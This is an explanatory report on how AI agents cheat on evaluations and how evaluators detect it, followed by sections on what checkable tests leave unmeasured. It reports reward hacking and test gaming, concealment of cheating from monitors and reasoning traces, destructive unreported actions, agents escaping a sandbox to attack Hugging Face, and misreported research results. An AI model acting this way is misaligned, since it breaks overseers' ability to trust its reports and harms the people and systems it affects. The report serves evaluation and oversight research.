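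The most current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI hazards that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

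| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could easily change, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

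Its definition covers more than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Free space, which is easy to check, increased as requested.

Older tests found very different rates of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its hacking exercises, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, reports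 that cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. An earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. Part of the gap between these last two figures is that Kouremetis counts a share of passes and NIST a share of all logs. Rates also depend on what an environment makes possible, such as searching the internet.

More capable models don't consistently cheat more. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates, which fits AISI's explanation better.

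For automated research, even a low rate of cheating can matter. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its attempts has a 70% chance of cheating at least once in 150 attempts. A successful cheat may well get the highest score and so be the result that a developer selects. The same can happen with the rare scoring bug described earlier, but here the agent looks for the bug on purpose.

Cheating can also leave an evaluator without a usable result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated, and METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

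### Which defenses work?

The simplest defense is to tell the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis tested two such instructions. The stricter one, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than without the instruction. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. A list of forbidden acts has the same weakness as a rubric that lists faults, because neither can be complete.

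Asking the agent afterwards is less useful. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably report their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading only the agent's written reasoning also misses a lot, because models often took a forbidden step without mentioning it there. In some cases the reasoning included the question of whether the step would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway.

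There is better evidence for reviewing the whole transcript, including every action. AISI does this with an AI monitor, which it revised several times and tested against cases of cheating that people had found. Its staff also read transcripts by hand. AISI believes that no undetected cheating inflated its published results, though it acknowledges that the monitor may miss some attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat. An AI judge detected clear-cut cases of cheating on it very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

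An AI monitor has an easier task than the AI judges that accepted blank answers elsewhere. It can check the transcript to see whether an agent edited the test file, and a fluent explanation doesn't change what the agent did. Ambiguous cases are harder, for example when an agent uses a shortcut that the task neither allows nor forbids.

Anthropic's monitor in the August study may also have missed some cheating. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. But AISI found that the previous version, Opus 4.7, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. If the agents in Anthropic's study sometimes did the same, the 39 cases are an undercount. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

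Another approach is to plant loopholes in the tasks and have a program record whether an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this, so no person or AI judge has to decide whether an agent used one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but it doesn't include cheating through any others.

Held-out data expose a different problem, methods that work only on the test used to develop them. They are most convincing when they come from a new domain and the agent receives no scores on them while it works. In Anthropic's first study, the agents could submit unlimited answers to the hidden test, which turned it into practice material. The second study withheld whole benchmarks until the end. Hidden data are less useful against an agent that can get the answers another way. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped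 from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Benchmark designers can also test the check before anyone relies on it. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends running a program that solves each task correctly to confirm that the task is possible, and examining odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. Designers can also run an agent that does nothing, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench in an afternoon.

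### Repairing a check and repairing a judge

A suspected fault in a check is usually easy to confirm. Anyone can rerun the repair through the tests and see the same error about a missing function name. An engineer who reads the test can see why a correct repair fails, change a line and rescore every earlier submission. Ding and Wu could work out how much of one model's CyberGym score came from the wrong flaws because each pass was a specific input they could re-examine.

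A fooled judge has no such line to change. Zhao and colleagues had to train a new judge to reject empty answers. Rewording a judge's instructions can fix one error and introduce others. People may not even agree on whether a judge was wrong about an essay or a piece of advice, whereas a programmer can usually show whether a piece of code does what the description requires.

Faults in a ground-truth check can still take years to find. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark, and three engineers independently checked every problem. It took until 2026 to establish how many faults they had missed, and the recommended replacement was no better. OpenAI says such faults are easier to find than they were recently because AI agents can now inspect tests and run code. In its second audit, agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks,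 while human engineers identified 249. The agents were more likely to miss tests that checked too little. Once models have memorized the solutions, the existing problems can't be repaired and new ones are needed.

A test that accepts bad work is also harder to notice than one that rejects good work, because it produces a pass like any other, whereas somebody eventually investigates a puzzling failure. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but not ones that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite separate work that looked for lenient tests and found incorrect repairs that passed on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems, enough to put 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard in the wrong order.

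## What does a checkable standard leave unmeasured?

Even a test suite that accepts every working program and rejects every broken one doesn't measure whether another programmer will be able to understand the program and change it a year later. The maintainers of a shared software project care a great deal about that, and their decisions about whether to merge a proposed change into the project give some idea of how much a passing test leaves out.

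### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task, averaging 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several symbols. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

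METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, each on a different task. None was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed every test. The table shows how common each kind of fault was.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
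| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. Passing the tests was therefore little evidence of good documentation or formatting, although four attempts are too few to be sure. The passing attempts were useful but unfinished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, about a third of the average time for the original work.

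The sample was also small. If one attempt in ten were mergeable, a sample of 15 would contain none about a fifth of the time. Both projects also have higher standards for documentation and testing than many smaller programs need. METR's staff, who don't maintain these projects, made all the judgments.

METR (2026) addressed that last weakness in March by recruiting four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers read 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

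The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

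The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. Many of their objections to the human patches seem to have been minor, since they rated those patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

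Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, problems that a better test suite could have caught. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of a program's behavior will detect. The proportions varied by model. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due only to code quality.

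Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits, because developers often write them to confirm one particular change. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those bugs.

The comparison favored the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in every passing attempt of the earlier study. It also put them at a disadvantage, because each model had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments on a patch and revises it. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and more recent models may do better.

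### Paying for only part of a job

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* notes that people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish whether it rained. Similarly, an employer can tie pay only to the parts of a job that both sides can check. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) notes that programmers write long, repetitive programs when an employer measures productivity in lines of code, and that managers put short-term sales ahead of long-term profit when a company ties bonuses to revenue.

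In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder at those but also gives them a reason to neglect the rest. Holmström and Milgrom applied this to proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and focus on the basic skills in the test. They showed that a flat wage can be the employer's best choice even if part of the job is easy to measure.

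A small example shows why. A programmer has ten hours and spends x of them on making a program work, which tests can check, and y of them on making it readable, which they can't. Suppose the result is worth

√(xy)

An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. A split of nine hours to one gives 3, and ten hours to none gives 0. If the programmer earns a flat wage and has no preference between the two kinds of work, the employer can get an even split by asking for it. But if the employer adds a bonus for each hour of x, however small, all ten hours go to x and the program is worth nothing, even if the tests are perfect.

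The example assumes three things: that the hours are fixed, that the programmer cares only about pay, and that the program is worthless if either part is missing. Relaxing any of these assumptions reduces the loss. If the programmer takes enough pride in the work to spend two hours on readability regardless of the bonus, the value is √(8 × 2) = 4. If the value is instead the sum x + y, the bonus does no harm.

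Rewarding x can even help if work on x also improves readability. Simplifying tangled code, for example, can make it both more reliable and easier to read. Suppose each hour of x improves readability as much as half an hour of y. Ten hours of x then give √(10 × 5), or about 7.1, and no other split does better. If each hour of x improves readability only as much as a quarter of an hour of y, ten hours of x give 5.0, while the best split gives about 5.8.

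Holmström and Milgrom's model turns this into a rule for how much to pay. If the worker does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus and luck plays no part in the measurement, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

bonus = value of that hour − d × value of an hour of unmeasured work

where d is the number of unmeasured hours that the extra hour displaces. Say an additional hour of either kind is worth $40. If measured work displaces unmeasured work hour for hour, d is 1 and the best bonus is zero. If it displaces half an hour, the best bonus is $20. If the two go together and an extra hour of measured work brings half an hour of the other with it, d is −0.5 and the best bonus is $60, more than the measured hour is worth by itself. (In the full model, noisy measurement lowers the bonus, because workers dislike pay that depends on luck.)

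The analogy with training a model is loose because the theory, like Wang and Huang's proof, assumes limited effort, whereas training a model to pass tests may make it a better programmer in every way. In METR's 2026 comparison, newer models scored higher on the tests than older ones, and maintainers also accepted a larger share of their code, so the unmeasured part was clearly not falling to zero. However, the models' developers had trained them in many ways, so the comparison can't show which kind of training made the code more acceptable.

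Gasser and colleagues think AI is more exposed to the problem than people are, because a model adapts directly to its evaluation. That seems right about the training loop. A programmer who gets a bonus for lines of code still has colleagues who complain about reading them, but a training algorithm responds only to the reward. Developers can, however, include other qualities in the reward and examine a model before they release it.

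Holmström and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure into another with weak ones. A developer could similarly train one model intensively to pass tests and have a second model, which was never rewarded for passing them, review the code for readability. The pressure to pass tests wouldn't directly affect the reviewer, but someone would still have to check whether its reviews were good.

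### Should evaluators keep to what they can check?

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) argues that a benchmark should leave out tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. The essay draws on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. A program must be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones almost without error. The instructions must also be clear enough that if two experts each wrote a checking program from them, both programs would accept the same solutions. Two experts checking whether a game had become more fun would probably write quite different programs.

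This rule makes sense because when an agent fails an ambiguous task, nobody knows whether it lacked ability or guessed the wrong interpretation. Bercovich has seen task authors delete words from the instructions for a solvable task until the agent failed, which makes the task look hard without making it a better test of skill.

But Bercovich also wants every task to be realistic, meaning that a professional would recognize it as part of their job, and the two requirements are in tension. A programmer's job includes writing code that colleagues can maintain. A benchmark that includes only the part of the job a program can check measures that part well but gives no score for the rest.

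A checkable standard still requires human judgment, but most of it happens earlier, when experts decide whether a task is realistic, whether its difficulty is interesting, and whether the checking program accepts every reasonable solution. Some tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours. An AI judge could only partly replace the experts, and once flagged the instructions as incomplete because a test assumed a person was less than three meters tall.

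*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes a prediction rather than a recommendation like Bercovich's. It starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Checking every fact in an essay, by contrast, can take longer than writing it. The Chinese commentary *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) summarizes Wei's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

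Five conditions make a task easy to verify in Wei's sense:

- there is an objectively right answer
- a check takes seconds
- many candidate answers can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
- the score is graded, so that it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them

A test suite does well on the first three. The fourth depends on what counts as quality. A good test suite closely tracks whether the program works, but METR's results suggest a much weaker connection to whether a maintainer would accept the code. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify, for example working out the answers to mathematics problems in advance or writing tests for a program. But it covers only the part of the work that those answers or tests capture.

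If Wei is right, the checkable parts of a job will improve faster than the others. In the earlier example, if the measured part x quadruples from 5 to 20 while y stays at 5, the value of the whole still rises, but it only doubles, from 5 to 10.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In June, Fortune (2026) reported economist Daron Acemoglu's similar argument that current models fail exactly where human judgment is most valuable.

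METR's data give only weak support to the idea that the gap is growing, at least in programming, though the evidence that the gap exists is much stronger. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

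Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that AI models become deceptive, flattering and overconfident because companies train them to raise imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. The companies also adjust the whole model for each new kind of task. He suspects this may distort its behavior elsewhere, though he says nobody can know for certain. He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that stay within clearly defined domains such as legal work.

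Some of the experiments described earlier support his suspicion. At Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to attempt sabotage, and a model confined to programming would have fewer opportunities for sabotage. But Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics also improved a model's answers to open-ended questions, and developers would lose such benefits if they kept every domain separate.

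A metric with fewer parts usually gives a model less to exploit, but it also tends to cover less of the work. Restricting a model to law doesn't avoid this tradeoff. A program can check that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that the quotations are accurate, but not whether the client should have settled.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the economist Joshua Gans objects that confining AI to safe domains would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organizations. He argues that most people's present uses of AI would not exist under such a policy. He would rather deal with AI's distortions as they appear, as societies already do with people's. This approach works for failures that someone notices quickly, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It works less well for neglected qualities, because a project may accumulate unreadable code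 for years before the code causes problems.

### What a verifiable-only rule would exclude from research

Bercovich's rule would greatly affect evaluations of scientific research. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each task described what scientists already believed and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's method and result. Only 30 tasks had a computable target, such as the accuracy of a program that outlines brain tumors in scans. The other 70 had a published answer, but agents got no feedback on whether they were getting closer to it.

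The 30 tasks follow the selection method of *NatureBench*, which accepts only problems that a program can score. The proportion therefore reflects how the researchers built their collection and doesn't estimate how much of science is checkable. The difference in content between the two groups is more informative. A language model labeled each paper with one of seven kinds of contribution, and four of those kinds appeared only among the 70.

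| Kind of contribution | What the paper does | Found among the 30 tasks with a target? |
|---|---|---|
| New regime | Extends a finding to conditions that nobody had measured | Yes |
| Method correction | Repairs a method that gives wrong answers | Yes |
| Incremental | Confirms or refines the accepted view | Yes |
| Mechanism | Explains why a known effect happens | No |
| Reconciliation | Resolves a contradiction between earlier results | No |
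| Scaling relation | Finds a rule that predicts many different systems | No |
| Overturned consensus | Shows that the accepted view was wrong | No |

The 70 tasks include explaining why certain molecules with nearly the same energy react very differently, and why studies disagree about how weather affects migration. The proposed answer to the second is that groups of people respond differently. A program could check whether a model that separates those groups predicts migration more accurately. Better predictions would support this explanation but not prove it, because a model can predict well for the wrong reasons.

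A benchmark that kept only the 30 would therefore reward agents for improving a known measure, but not for explaining a puzzle or showing that a field had been mistaken. Developers who trained on that benchmark, or used it to choose between models, would be in the same position as the employer who pays for x alone.

But the line between the groups isn't fixed. One of the 70 tasks is about forecasting floods on rivers without gauges, and another is about finding a formula that links tiny earthquakes to how easily fluid flows through rock. An evaluator with suitable data could score predictions in both cases, which is the kind of preparation Wei describes. This would be harder for the task of agreeing on names for foods that seem to be addictive, because the result is a recommendation to other researchers.

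A number can be correct without answering the important question. In one run, an agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could beat a neural network at predicting how much heating and cooling a building needs. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was correct, and a program could have confirmed it. But the neural network had failed to train properly and did barely better than always predicting the average, so the comparison didn't show whether the simple model could beat a properly trained one. The agent wrote in its review that the main finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

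Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of models and software on every task. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. The AI judge that made these assessments agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in its verdicts on this type of failure than on others, such as code that contradicts the report.

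Computable targets didn't solve the problem on the 30 tasks that had them. One task was to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. For one equation, the agent found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted it, scoring an error of almost zero without reading the training data. Fei and colleagues conclude that adding a score mostly gives agents something new to game. They recommend checking from outside the run whether the method supports the conclusion. In the building study, someone would have to look at the neural network's results and recognize that the comparison was unfair.

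## How can experts judge work that cannot be checked?

Close reading by specialists, which the building study needed, is the main alternative to anchoring. The specialists judge the work as a whole, without first reducing it to things a program can check.

Science relies on expert judgment in peer review, and a few developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences to see whether reviewers accept them. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) calls peer review a weak measure of research ability. Conference reviewers are short of time, and many aren't experts on the papers they receive. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter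 of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 bad papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

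The first test, in July 2026, used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS. The question in one was whether a developer can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The task in the other was to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting processors, and web access. It could also get reviews from a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

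The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but rejected both papers.

| Reviewer's score | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
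| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

One fault in the personality paper was its metric. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the result mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. A model that had learned only the vocabulary would score well. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure potentially circular and objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand.

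In the detector paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the prediction model, found none that beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. A program that rechecked every number in the paper would not have caught this error.

### What the logs revealed

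The researchers also spent over a hundred hours analyzing logs of what the agents did, according to their summary of the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found that both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas too soon. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, without trying the two alternatives in its plan. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on artificial data, and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

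The separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. They answered fundamental objections by adding caveats or making smaller claims, when they needed to run better experiments. By the end, the AI reviewer was complaining about a 40-line block of hedging in the personality paper, in which the agents argued with hypothetical reviewers.

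Both human reviewers agreed that the papers' caveats dealt adequately with their limitations, which satisfied one part of the review form. Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty but gave it the lowest possible overall score. Under a rubric that adds up points, the same caveats could have earned credit, much as safety disclaimers did in the medical experiments.

The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported result. Instead, the agents tended to abandon attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions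 to double-check such work, caught all five.

Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The setup may have encouraged the agents to settle early, because they had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found no answer.

### How much do two rejections prove?

Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. If each paper had a 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are little evidence against that forecast. The forecast would become implausible by the usual 5% standard only after nine rejections in a row. The low scores and the logs are more informative than the verdicts, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

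The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the human team's paper. The agent had never seen the human team's paper, so this would be a poor reason to mark the agent's paper down, though most of Africa's objections don't depend on that comparison. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, so they weren't independent of the people who designed the test.

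Some of the study's core team are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and the results fit that view. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which two of them wrote with Rishi Bommasani, argues that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this possible bias at length and describe where their collaborators disagreed with them. They also published the reviews so that others could judge, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

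A reader of the summary on AI as Normal Technology raised another objection, that the test measures Opus 4.8 together with OpenClaw, the software that lets it use tools and work for days. How an agent divides its time, or when it judges its work good enough, may depend on that software as much as on the model. OpenClaw also had a bug that crashed the agent's session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, and each restart lost some of the information the agent was using. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways.

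To check, they gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on the company's own agent software, Codex. This agent improved on the main runs by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. The setup restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and unlike the main runs, it spent the whole $3,000, in just over two days and with nearly 100 hours left. This suggests that the software was a large part of why the main runs left money unspent. The experiments were weak with both combinations of model and software. But the model and the software both changed, so one extra run can't separate their effects.

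Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. AI models also did poorly in another expert-graded test, reported in November 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation resembles research because both require deciding what would count as good evidence.

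### Projects in the real world

Shadow evaluations are one kind of open-world evaluation. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, uses that term for tests on a few messy tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in real settings. Evaluators may step in when an agent hits an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, and they judge the work mainly by studying what the agent did rather than by averaging scores.

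In their own first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

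Apple's approval was a real outcome that the agent didn't control, but it was an imperfect check. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though the agent had invented a phone number for the application and the app's sound switch didn't work. The researchers noticed the invented number only in a later round of reading the logs.

A single success like this shows that an agent can do something, but is little evidence of how often it will. Kapoor and colleagues warn that results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between different agents, so open-world evaluations are a poor way to rank models. Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. In one example they describe, two agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed and resorted to reward hacking when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

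The Remote Labor Index uses human judgment on a larger set of projects, which makes it possible to compare models. Agents receive real freelance jobs, and people compare each result with a professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

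Raters who have the professional's version in front of them can see what a good result looks like, so an agent should find it harder to impress them with polished but thin work. They can still miss faults that don't show. For example, a website might look as good as the professional's but have code that nobody can maintain.

A small bias among raters can't explain a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Agents are clearly improving quickly at some open-ended work, so the rejections of July 2026 may not reflect what current models can do. But a freelance client normally says what the finished product should be, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly at deciding what evidence would answer the question.

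### Do reviewers need more than the paper?

Any careful reader could see the circular measure in the personality paper, but selective reporting is harder to detect because the evidence of it is in the experiments the paper leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers about it.

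Researchers in machine learning normally use one set of data to train a model, a second (the validation data) to choose between versions, and a third (the test data) only once, to measure the final choice. Choosing by test score inflates the result, as it did when Anthropic's agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked them from best to worst, and reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

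| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. A reader of the final paper would see one good result and have no way of knowing about the other four.

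In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method tested honestly should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs without having looked at the test labels. In these and some other runs, it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

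Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four faults in research projects: selective reporting, a poor choice of benchmark, misuse of metrics, and leaks of test data into training. Half of the projects it examined for each fault had that fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while its rate of false alarms on sound projects barely changed, from 25% to 27%.

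The auditor would still be too inaccurate to reject papers automatically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers report their results selectively. At those rates, the auditor would flag 67 of them, along with 243 sound papers, so only about one in five flags would be correct. A human expert would have to review all 310 flagged papers.

Luo and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, who might do better or might lack the patience for long logs. They also planted some of the faults by hand, particularly data leaks and misused metrics, and these may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Still, no reviewer, human or AI, can find an omitted experiment by reading only the paper, which is a good reason to require the logs.

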